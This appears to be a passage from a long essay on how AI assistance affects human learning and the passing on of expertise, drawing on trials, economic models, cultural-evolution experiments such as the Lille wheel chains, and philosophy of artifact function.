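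In all these trials, results differed by how people used the assistant. In the Contractor and Reyes trial, the gains went mainly to people who asked the assistant to explain things, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the trials that found harm, the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions rather than hints. The researchers made these comparisons afterwards, between people who had chosen for themselves how to use the assistant, but the results are similar across different subject areas.

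Colonoscopy fits this pattern too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI detection did better colonoscopies later, when they worked independently. With only six doctors, this is only a hint, but it is plausible. A trainee who sees a box appear around a polyp still has to steer the camera, and she learns immediately what she overlooked. A programmer who receives a finished function doesn't get that feedback unless she looks for it.

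### Supervising agents

People who delegate a task to an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps by itself, are usually supposed to supervise it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is Bainbridge's problem again: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent keeps asking its user for permission to continue, until she approves without reading. It produces reasoning, plans and edits faster than anyone can review them, so experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is right if it passes its tests. The user also spends less time on the work that would teach her to notice a mistake.

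The first generation of operators Bainbridge described had at least run their plants by hand. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who takes up an unfamiliar task with an agent may never develop the basic skills needed to supervise its work. They also worry that developers will train future models on the approvals of inattentive users, which would make the next agents worse.

The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, many of them short experiments or developers' accounts of their own work. None of these studies follows the same supervisors for years to see whether they get worse at catching errors. The claim about attention is better supported than the claim about lasting loss of skill, because researchers have known since the 1950s that people are poor at keeping watch when little happens.

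### Who works beside whom

The trials deal with one person and one tool. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Ide (2026) asks what happens to a whole profession when machines take over the tasks that beginners used to do. In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A project needs one expert and *N* routine tasks. Machines can do *I* of these and novices do the rest, so each expert takes on *N − I* novices. The novices pick up the expert's tacit knowledge by working beside her, and they enter the next period exactly as skilled as she was.

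There are as many novices as experts, and each project needs several novices, so only the best experts can find enough of them. The other experts don't work. The next generation therefore consists of people who learned from the best, and skill rises. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (*N − I*)^θ each generation, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the top experts stand further above the rest. Automating more of the novices' tasks reduces *N − I* and so slows growth.

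A made-up example of bridge inspectors shows how the formula works. Each generation has 1,000 seniors and 1,000 juniors, and θ is one half. The weakest senior has a skill of 1, and the best 250 have skills of 2 or more, with an average of 4. Each project needs four juniors, so those 250 seniors run 250 projects. Output, measured as the number of projects times average skill, is 1,000. All 1,000 juniors learn from the best quarter of seniors. When they become seniors, the weakest has a skill of 2, skill at every other rank has also doubled, and output is 2,000.

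Now a machine takes over the work of two of the four juniors and does it better, which raises each project's output by 21 per cent. Each senior needs only two juniors, so 500 seniors can run projects. The best 500 have skills of 1.41 or more, and average 2.83. Total output rises at once to 500 × 2.83 × 1.21, or about 1,710. But half the juniors now learn from seniors who would not have had any juniors before. The weakest member of the next generation has a skill of 1.41 instead of 2, and the gap widens with each generation.

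| | Output without the machine | Output with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| When the machine arrives | 1,000 | 1,710 |
| One generation later | 2,000 | 2,420 |
| Two generations later | 4,000 | 3,420 |
| Three generations later | 8,000 | 4,840 |

If a generation lasts thirty years, growth falls from about 2.3 per cent a year to about 1.2. Every junior has a job throughout, so an economist looking at employment would see nothing wrong. For the first thirty years, output would also make the machine look like a great success.

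Ide argues that juniors can't prevent this by paying for a place with the best seniors, because they have no savings and can't borrow against a skill that a bank can't repossess. All they can offer is cheap labour, and their wage can't fall below zero. A machine that does their work makes that labour less valuable. The best seniors then automate tasks without counting what the lost places would have been worth to later generations. Ide shows that this can reduce total present and future income if people care enough about the future.

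The result reverses if the machine also saves the experts' time. If each of the best 250 inspectors can now run two projects, with two juniors on each, all 1,000 juniors still learn from the best quarter, and the profession can use the machine without slowing its growth. Technology that creates new work for novices also speeds up learning. Which of these happens depends on how much of an expert's attention a project takes, and Ide reads the early evidence on generative AI as closer to displacement.

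The premise that people learn by working near experts has some support. Emanuel and colleagues, whom Ide cites, studied office closures and later returns to the office at a large American firm, and found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and went on to write better code. But the basic version of Ide's model assumes that a novice copies her mentor perfectly and learns nothing from the machine, and the second assumption looks too pessimistic given the trials in which people learned from an assistant. The mechanism probably matters most for knowledge that only a few people have, such as the theory of an old program. If the last person who has it gives every small repair to an agent, she will have no junior colleague learning from her when she retires.

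### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

There are signs in United States hiring that AI is displacing beginners. Ide reports a 2025 study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to firms that did not, while senior employment held steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to others, and in August 2026 they put the gap at 19 per cent.

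Evidence from other countries is less clear. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had cut hiring much, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs that AI barely affects, which suggests another cause. Ide mentions further studies that disagree with the American ones. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers used chatbots widely and reorganised their tasks, with hardly any effect on earnings. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI seemed to displace young office workers but help young production workers.

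All these studies count jobs or pay, and none measures learning. In Ide's model, the slowdown comes from a change in who teaches the juniors, and it can happen without any job losses. So neither the steady headcount in France nor the fall in American hiring proves whether skills are being passed on as before. Testing the model would require tracking which firms and which seniors the displaced juniors ended up with. The only evidence so far is anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

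### A shared stock that people stop adding to

Most people learn something general as a by-product of solving their own problems, and some of it reaches others. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault to get her own system running. If she also writes up what she found on a public question-and-answer site for programmers, such as Stack Overflow, many people benefit but she gains little.

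Their model distinguishes general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of one's own case. A doctor needs both the principles of disease and the facts about the patient in front of her, and the facts are useless to her without the principles. Effort produces both kinds. AI advice in the model supplies only knowledge of the particular case, so it replaces the part of learning that people have a private reason to do. Write *X* for the shared stock of general knowledge, *E* for everyone's effort together, *k* for how much of that effort reaches the stock, and *d* for how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. The next period's stock, *X′*, then follows from

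1/*X′* = 1/(*X* + *kE*) + *d*.

If nobody makes an effort, *E* is zero and the stock of general knowledge shrinks every period. People try harder when the stock is large, because general knowledge makes their own findings more useful, and they try less when AI advice is accurate. A more accurate AI therefore helps everyone today but leaves the next cohort with a smaller stock, and so with less reason to make an effort.

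In the model, whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. If it is above 4, the community has a tipping point. A stock that starts above that point recovers, and one that starts below it shrinks to nothing. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock is large enough to recover. Everyone then receives excellent advice about their own case, but it is worthless because nobody has the general knowledge to use it.

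An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, meaning that if the reward for studying fell by a tenth, people would cut their studying by about a third. In the model, the threshold is lower when contributions to the shared stock fall faster than effort does. If contributions are proportional to the square of effort, an elasticity of 2 is enough. But nobody has measured the elasticity in any profession, which is the main complaint in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a critical but sympathetic appraisal. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to differ between fields, since hospitals require doctors to complete years of training whatever AI can do, while nobody requires a hobbyist programmer to train. They also reject popular summaries that turned a result about certain conditions into a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge.

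Even below the threshold, making AI more accurate improves welfare in the model only up to a point. Beyond that, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. One possible remedy is for a regulator to make AI advice less accurate on purpose. If shared knowledge had run down, the regulator would withhold the advice until people had rebuilt it, then allow advice up to the level of accuracy that is best for welfare. Kallel and El Louadi think no government could carry this out. They prefer the model's other remedy, more effective pooling of what people learn, which always helps in the model.

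The closest thing to evidence is that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The model predicts such a drop if people stop working things out in public. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and internal company documents, where the researchers can't count it. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and learn generally useful things from them. Kallel and El Louadi regard this as the central test, because the mechanism would fail if people systematically did so.

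The model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is out of date in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and games. The authors also analyze a version in which AI adds a steady flow of its own discoveries. In that version, the stock of general knowledge settles at a low positive level instead of falling to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers that level.

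In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins makes a related objection about the people in the model. Each of them lives for one period and makes an effort for private gain. Real communities also contain older members who no longer compete for that gain and spend their time passing on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every society anthropologists have studied remain productive long after they can have children and spend much of that time helping younger relatives survive. Such people would keep adding to the stock of knowledge after novices had stopped, so it could never fall to zero. Robbins concludes that companies should create posts for senior practitioners who check and correct what AI produces.

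Robbins is right about the mathematics, since a steady flow from experienced people would have the same effect in the equation as a steady flow of AI discoveries. It would probably delay the problem by several decades. But Robbins assumes that beginners will keep becoming experienced, which Ide's model calls into question. An engineer who will be sixty in 2060 is twenty-six now. She may be learning her trade with an agent that writes most of her code, and it isn't obvious what she'll be able to teach beginners.

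## Can a technology keep improving while nobody understands it?

What that engineer can teach matters only if the beginners need to understand the systems they inherit. Some anthropologists doubt that people have ever needed to understand their technology to improve it. According to their cultural niche hypothesis, people copy what works for others, and now and then someone changes a detail, perhaps by accident or for a mistaken reason. If the result is better, others copy that too. Over many generations, this could produce tools that no single person could have designed. According to the rival cognitive niche hypothesis, people improve their tools by working out causes and effects, usually within a lifetime.

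If the cultural niche hypothesis is right, the pessimist's argument has a gap, because people who inherit a system they can't explain might still improve it by keeping the changes that turn out well.

### A wheel on a ramp

Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran the best-known test in Lille and published it in 2019. University students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, for 20,736 possible wheels.

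Two things determine the wheel's speed. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to spin. A wheel with more weight at the top and on the downhill side tips forward and starts faster. The best wheel is a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to get a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries and saw the speed after every one. The next student in the chain, whom they never met, received their last two settings and speeds, and part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did. After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

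On the last try, the wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains and 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time for a metre from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel did about 154, so four handovers had achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible gain. But the students' understanding of why the wheels worked did not improve. The first students got 4.60 of the ten questions right and the fifth got 4.47, where guessing would give about 3.3.

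In another 14 chains, the students could also write a short theory for their successor, starting with "The wheel covers the distance faster when". This made little difference to the wheel's speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one about shifting weight to the top and the downhill side, and only six got both. The other 18 got something irrelevant.

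Students who were given a half-true theory about the axle did better on the questions about the axle and worse on the questions about shifting weight. Students who were told about shifting weight showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because they built the kind of wheel the theory recommended and never saw what other kinds would do. Students without any theory who happened to build only balanced wheels also understood one factor better than the other. With two factors, the gain on one roughly cancels the loss on the other. The Lille team expected a partial theory to do more harm in a technology with many factors, such as a bow.

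### Did understanding really stay flat?

A group of psychologists in Lyon who were writing an article on the importance of reasoning read these results with some dismay. One of them recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they noticed a flaw in the test a few weeks later. "No difference" was never the right answer, so a student who assumed that the three answers were equally common would choose it for about a third of the pairs and lose those marks however much she knew.

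The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported that the wheel improved along the chains, as in Lille, but that understanding rose with it. They concluded that people improve technology by reasoning about how objects behave, often without words, and that other people's work gives them something to reason about. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, found the same when students received only partial or degraded information from their predecessor. The students' wheels became more alike, whereas a degraded record should have slowed them down or led the chains in different directions if they could only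 copy.

A Swedish and South African team repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). Everyone could pass on a theory. In six chains the team also asked people to explain their choices as they worked, and in six others people passed on their two best settings instead of their last two, but neither change made much difference. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the ten-question test rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheel. But the written theories, which the team marked from 0 to 4, improved steadily over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels.

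Högberg and colleagues blame the test for this mismatch, because the participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them, which is a different skill. They conclude that learning from others and reasoning about causes can't be separated, so an experiment of this kind can't show which of them drives technology.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems because understanding includes several abilities. The Lille test measured whether people could predict the behaviour of wheels they hadn't built, and the Gothenburg marks measured whether they could explain what they had done. People may well get better at explaining a wheel without getting much better at predicting the next one. The Gothenburg result also has a weakness. Each person had the previous theory on the screen while working, so a good theory could improve down the chain as the wheel did, with each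 person copying it and adding a phrase.

The Lille researchers have since pointed out that they never denied that reasoning plays a part, only that improvement depends on people's understanding growing. Their students didn't move the weights at random, since most had a sensible hunch about where to put them. So nobody has shown that a technology improves when people understand nothing about it. The better-supported claim is that a chain of people can come close to the best possible design even when few of them could explain more than half of why it works.

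It is also unclear how much the chain itself contributed, since one student with 25 tries might have done just as well. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) doubt that it would be fair to compare a chain with a lone learner who gets as much time as the whole chain, as critics of such experiments want. The lone learner remembers everything she has tried, while each newcomer in a chain receives only a small part of what the last person found out, but the lone learner may also get bored. Derex and colleagues still hold that a technology needs only "selective copying of successful solutions" to improve.

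### Manioc and bows

A session in Lille lasted about twenty minutes, and no one's food depended on the result. The standard example with higher stakes is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that feeds people across the tropics. The bitter varieties grow well in poor soil partly because they release cyanide, which keeps insects away but can also poison people.

The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich described how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make bitter manioc roots safe, in a book chapter that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces at length. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Processing manioc takes about a quarter of their day. Societies in the Americas that have lived on bitter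 manioc for thousands of years show no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning.

Henrich imagined a mother who drops the steps that seem pointless. She finds that boiling removes the bitter taste and nobody gets an upset stomach, and she has more time for her children. Years later her family begins to fall ill, with swollen necks or paralysed legs, and she is unlikely to connect this with a change she made so long before. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, because a person can't readily infer what each step does. He argues that people who trusted inherited practice more than their own reasoning survived better, and that natural selection has therefore made humans inclined to trust it.

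Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, thought there might be a simpler explanation. Most of the hard work comes early and has an obvious benefit, since it removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness. Only the final wait has no visible effect on health, and it takes no effort. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide left after each step, whether the wait changed the taste. Dufour answered that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often remark on how good a woman's bread is. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may like the taste because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

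On either account, the women don't need to know about cyanide. But if Mercier and Morin are right, the women make the bread they like best, which happens to be safe, rather than copying blindly.

The other well-studied case is the bow of the Hadza, a people of north-central Tanzania, some of whom still live largely by hunting and gathering. More than 95 per cent of the men own a bow, and hunters use it to get most of the meat they eat. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. They asked, for instance, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to pull, or if the string sat further from the wood. Robert Boyd, the third member of the team, had also worked on the Lille experiment and is one of the main proponents of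 the cultural niche hypothesis.

The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no small group of experts knew much more than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Harris concluded that makers can do without complete understanding but are more likely to understand some parts of the bow than others.

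Högberg and colleagues' objection to the wheel test may also apply here. A man may feel that a bow is too stiff, shave it until it is right, and still answer a question about string distance wrongly. An interview would miss this tacit knowledge.

Neither case shows how the technology became good. The people who make manioc bread and Hadza bows today preserve a good design, but nobody could interview the people who improved it. An earlier bow maker may have known exactly why the string should sit a certain distance from the bow, and passed on the distance without the explanation. The housing-benefit programmers similarly left behind a threshold and a waiting time without explaining them.

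Copying also preserves steps that do nothing. *Variation matters*, an article on experimental archaeology, describes an education researcher called Sylvia who always cut both ends off a ham before roasting it, because she had watched her mother do so as a child. Years later her mother saw this and asked why. Sylvia couldn't say, and her mother explained that she had never had a pan big enough for a whole ham. Sylvia lost a little meat each time, too little to make anyone drop the habit. To the cook, this useless step looks just like the Tukanoans' useful one, since in each case she does it because her mother did.

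### Why pass on the reasons

O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) reply to Henrich and the Lille team in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*. They accept that people can copy a technique successfully without knowing why it works, as long as nothing changes. To show what can go wrong when something does change, they describe an apprentice who learns to wrap an arrow shaft with sinew just below the stone tip. The sinew seems to hold the tip on, but its main job is to stop the shaft splitting on impact. If she moves somewhere without sinew, she may use a copper ring, which holds the tip but doesn't stop the shaft splitting. If her teachers had told her what the sinew was for, she might have wrapped the shaft in cloth instead.

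Reasons also help people choose between techniques when a trial would do too much damage. Villagers could learn which knot holds a canoe best by waiting for a storm and seeing which canoes stay tied, but they would lose fewer canoes by asking the owners why they tied their knots as they did and copying the one whose answer makes sense. People can improve the reasons too. Someone who believes that hawk feathers are best for arrows because hawks fly fast will keep looking for hawks, but if they work out that the feathers are good because they twist into a spiral, they can use turkey feathers, which are easier to find.

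All three examples are invented, and O'Madagain and Tomasello have no measurements of how much faster technology improves when people give reasons. But one real case of a change in circumstances concerns manioc, or cassava, which spread to Africa and is now a staple in several countries there. People who live for weeks on poorly processed bitter cassava and little protein can develop konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 reported cases up to 2009 and thought the true number was much higher. Outbreaks tend to come with drought or war. Hungry families take short cuts in processing, and drought can also raise the toxins in the plant so much that traditional methods no longer remove enough, so even a family that follows every step may fall ill. In Mozambique in 1981, health workers at first suspected a virus.

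People who knew that the steps remove a poison, and that the roots contain more of it in a dry year, would at least have a reason to process the roots for longer. For many, that wouldn't have been enough, because they had nothing else to eat while they waited. Nzwalo and Cliff treat the disease as mainly one of poverty.

Researchers have since taught villages to wet the flour before cooking it, which removes much of the remaining cyanide. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30 to 40 per cent of households took this up in two Mozambican villages, and fewer in a third. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where new cases appear every year, 68 to 94 per cent did. People adopted the method where they could see what it prevented. Mozambique had had few or no new cases since the rains returned to normal, so households could not see that neighbours who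 used the method did better. Their only reason to start was the explanation they had been given, and most had not acted on it.

The argument for passing on reasons assumes that the reasons are right, but in Lille most weren't. A third of the inherited theories were irrelevant, and more than half were incomplete. The apprentice with the copper ring also had a reason, but it was wrong and misled her.

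Henrich even thinks that some practices work better if nobody understands them. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests this may have helped because the cracks were probably more or less random, so the hunters didn't keep returning to the same places and the caribou couldn't learn to avoid them. A hunter who stopped believing in the bones would have gone back to his hunches. But this is mainly an argument against partial understanding, since a hunter who understood why the bones helped could have drawn lots instead.

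### Who chose the goal

In the wheel experiments, the experimenters decided in advance what counted as better by telling the students to make the wheel fast. The students saw the speed on the screen straight away and could not disagree that 146 was better than 124. Under these conditions, keeping whatever scores best can largely replace knowing why it scores well. Wiener's checkers programs improved in a similar way, with wins and losses as the score.

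If the Lille team had asked for the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom, the chains of students would presumably have got better at making one, without understanding any more than before. The students could not have learned from their results that slowness was a silly goal. Selection can therefore replace knowledge of how to reach a goal, but it works towards whatever goal the score measures. Slow, rare or misleading results cause further problems, but this limit would remain even if the results were perfect.

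Customs have no experimenter to set the goal, but they do have a kind of score, since a practice spreads when the people who follow it stay healthy, have children and attract imitators. The University of Notre Dame page objects to Henrich that this process favours traditions that help people survive, which needn't be more moral, truthful, pleasant or efficient. The manioc procedure protects the Tukanoans from cyanide but takes up a quarter of the women's day. If it had taken half the day, families who followed it might still have outlived those who didn't, and the custom would have survived. Its long survival therefore doesn't show whether the women find it acceptable to keep spending that much time on it.

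The same thing could happen to the benefits program. Suppose a hundred local offices each set their own waiting period for people who move often, and every year each office copies the one that spent least on doubtful claims. An office with a longer wait spends less because some claimants give up or move away before the money is due, so the wait would grow from year to year. The program would be improving by the only figure anyone compares, and nobody would need to know how it worked or remember the fraudsters in the empty flats.

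A clerk who did know about them could object that the delay no longer prevented any fraud, and that the office was saving money at the expense of people who were entitled to it. She could say this even if she didn't know the best waiting period. A student in Lille couldn't have named the best wheel in advance either.

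## Can a system's purpose be worked out from the system itself?

The clerk in that example can object because she knows about the fraudsters. Suppose nobody does, and only the program and its payment records survive. Archaeologists often have this problem with objects whose makers left no explanation, and philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a thing *for* something. The argument matters in practice to an heir because each answer would have her look for a different kind of evidence, and some of that evidence disappears with the makers.

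### Where a purpose comes from

The obvious answer is that a thing's purpose is whatever its maker meant it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes Karen Neander's version of this view, in which a designer gives an object a function by choosing it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. A woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. To find a purpose of this kind, someone who inherits a system needs evidence of what its maker intended, such as a memo, a diary or the maker's own memory. The benefits office threw its memo away, so on this view the six-week delay has a definite purpose that nobody there can discover.

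In Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's account, a designer draws up a use plan, a way of using an object to reach some end, along with reasons to think the object's physical make-up will allow it. She passes the plan to users, who pass it to other users. Someone who inherits the object can then learn its purpose from a manual or an older colleague without ever meeting the designer, but only if the plan has been passed down intact. The benefits staff have a plan of sorts, since they teach new colleagues that the delay is a verification step, but no one could supply the reasons that should come with it.

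Ruth Millikan looked to history instead. Very roughly, Millikan says a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did something, and it exists because they did it. Can openers are for opening cans because earlier ones opened cans, so people kept making them. A rusty one that opens nothing still has that function, so the theory can describe it as broken. A new invention isn't a copy of anything, and Millikan held that it takes its function from the intention behind it, even if it never works. Beth Preston drops that exception, arguing that intentions are copied too, since people intend to make plates only where there are already plates. Eaton, in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, also defends the historical theory and rejects makers' intentions, current uses and capacities as alternatives.

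An heir who takes this view needs to know which versions people copied and why. For software, she might be able to find out which versions they copied, since many organisations keep every version of a program. The benefits office's versions would show that programmers kept the delay for thirty years, but not whether they kept it because it stopped fraud or because nobody dared to remove it.

All of these theories depend on records or people. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, proposed one that needs only the working system, because it asks what a part contributes to something larger and not why the part is there. He defined a part's function as whatever capacity of the part we have to mention to explain how the whole does something. We say that the heart functions as a pump because pumping explains how the body moves food and oxygen around. The heart also makes a noise, but we don't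 call that its function, because the noise doesn't help explain how the body does this.

Cummins imagined an ancient building that collapsed, so that a block of stone fell on a zodiac mosaic and stuck there. For centuries the local people have told the time by its shadow. A visitor who says the stone works as a sundial is right, but he would be wrong to add that it is there because it casts a shadow, since nobody put it there. Cummins deliberately left out designers' intentions, partly because they are often unknown and partly because real and intended functions may differ. He thought such a difference likely in complex computers, among other things.

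This approach is weak for an heir because the answer depends on which ability of the larger system she chooses to explain. If she wants to explain how the benefits office forecasts its need for cash, the delay's function is to supply the list of held claims that the forecasting program reads. If she wants to explain how the office keeps its spending down, the delay's function is to make some claimants give up. Both are real functions in Cummins's sense, though no programmer intended either. The analysis would leave out the fraud ring, because the rule no longer catches anyone.

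### What would it be good at?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people who inherit a system can often work out its purpose by assuming that it was well designed and asking what it would be good at. He called this approach the design stance. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett, 1990) gives the example of the Antikythera mechanism, a complicated assembly of bronze gears that divers found in an ancient Greek shipwreck in 1900. It might have been a clock, or the works of a moving statue. Researchers calculated how fast each wheel would turn and found that the periods fitted what the Greeks knew of the motions of the planets. Because the mechanism would have made a good model of the heavens, Dennett concluded that it was almost certainly built as one.

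The same reasoning can rule a purpose out. The French architect Viollet-le-Duc thought the *cerce*, a device medieval builders used in making cathedral vaults, was a movable support. The historian John Fitchen showed that it would have been too weak when extended, and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. Fitchen concluded that it was an adjustable template.

Dennett concluded from this that the inventor "is just another user", with an advantage in knowing what the device can do but no final say over what it is for. He applied this to robots whose designers have lost the blueprints, or whose behaviour has changed in ways the designers can no longer decipher. Someone who studied such a robot in its present surroundings might interpret it better than its designers could.

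But a thing may be best at something it was never made for. Dennett's example is the old flatiron, which by today's standards makes a much better bookend than an iron. An heir who had never seen anyone press a shirt, and who judged by performance alone, would take it for a bookend. The psychologist Paul Bloom disagreed with Dennett, arguing that even if people used every flatiron in the world as a doorstop, we would not classify them as doorstops. He thought that people treat an object's shape and use as clues to what its maker intended. Someone who has only the object would do much the same work under either view, though, because she has to start from the design.

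Sometimes a system's design doesn't reveal its purpose. Roman dodecahedra are small hollow objects of copper alloy, made between the second and fourth centuries. Since 1739 people have dug up about 130 of them, at places from Britain to Serbia but none in the Roman heartland of Italy. Each has twelve five-sided faces, with a knob on every corner and a round hole in each face, and the holes on a single object differ in width. The outside is well finished, there are no letters or numbers, and few of the objects show any wear. No surviving Roman text or picture refers to them, and scholars have published more than fifty explanations.

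Dennett's method rules out several proposed uses of the dodecahedron. A surveyor's range-finder should have a scale, and the dodecahedron has none. A frame for knitting the fingers of gloves needn't be bronze, and the earliest record of knitting on such a frame dates from 1535. The dodecahedron is also too light for the head of a mace. A gauge for checking coins is a little more promising, since several dodecahedra turned up in hoards of coins. If it was a charm or a fortune-telling device, as others suggest, the method can't help, because neither works. Preston calls these phantom functions, and they are a problem for every theory that ties a thing's purpose to its performance.

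Modern astronomers can check the many numbers in the Antikythera mechanism's gears against what they know independently about the planets, and those numbers could easily have failed to match. The dodecahedron has few features to check against anything, and the practice it belonged to has vanished. The benefits rule is more like the dodecahedron because it consists only of a threshold of two moves and a wait of forty-two days, which would suit many purposes moderately well.

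### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, thought it misguided to guess at a system's purpose. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve, and preferred to start from its behaviour rather than from managers' good intentions. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways before the garage had fixed the old fault. The company may have seen this as a system for tying up as little money as possible in spares, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them.

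If we literally define a system's purpose as whatever it does, we cannot describe any system as failing. A boiler that has stopped heating the house would count as working, because its purpose would now be to keep the house cold. In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander made the same objection on Astral Codex Ten, listing absurd consequences. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would have the purpose of curing two-thirds of them, and New York's buses would have the purpose of emitting four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone, but cancer is difficult to cure. Unless we distinguish its aim from its results, we cannot ask why it failed to cure the other third.

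Many readers defended a milder version of Beer's saying (abbreviated as POSIWID), which Alexander sums up in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. If a system keeps failing at its official purpose and people leave it alone, they may be getting something else out of it. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering but objects that Beer's phrase makes it sound like the only possible explanation.

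The milder version is a good rule of thumb when the people in charge know what a system does and could stop it, because leaving it alone is then a choice. Neither is true in the benefits office. Nobody there has connected the delay with families losing their flats, and the one programmer who tried to remove it broke another program. An outsider applying the rule would conclude that the office wanted to punish people for moving, when the delay has survived only because no one understands it.

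Beer also concedes something to his critics in his examples. He lived forty miles from a main-line station, and concluded that the purpose of the railways was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He was joking, but his point was that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". If so, his saying doesn't let us work out a purpose from the system alone, because the observer chooses which of the many things it does to call its purpose. The saying is still a good way to begin an inquiry, since the effects can at least be observed.

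### A chip under the microscope

Seeing what a system does is harder than Beer's saying suggests, even for someone who can record all of its activity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of brain research on a machine whose workings engineers know completely. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, with a near-identical version in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had removed the casing from one of these chips, photographed it through a microscope and traced the connections between all 3,510 transistors. Their simulation was accurate enough to run the old games.

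Jonas and Kording had this simulated chip start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviour. They first disabled one transistor at a time, much as a neurologist studies what patients can't do after an injury. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needs and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the purpose of any of them is to run *Donkey Kong*.

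"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also describes a search for transistors whose activity followed what was on the screen, as neuroscientists look for brain cells that respond to a particular sight. A few switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot drawn, although none of them had anything directly to do with brightness. A method for detecting which regions influence which got some connections right, such as the influence of the registers, which hold the numbers in use, on the accumulator, which collects results. In one game, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that reduces all the activity to a few underlying patterns found the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

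"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports real facts about the chip, but they don't show what an engineering student learns, which is that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out, stores the result and repeats. Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more data would not have given them that explanation.

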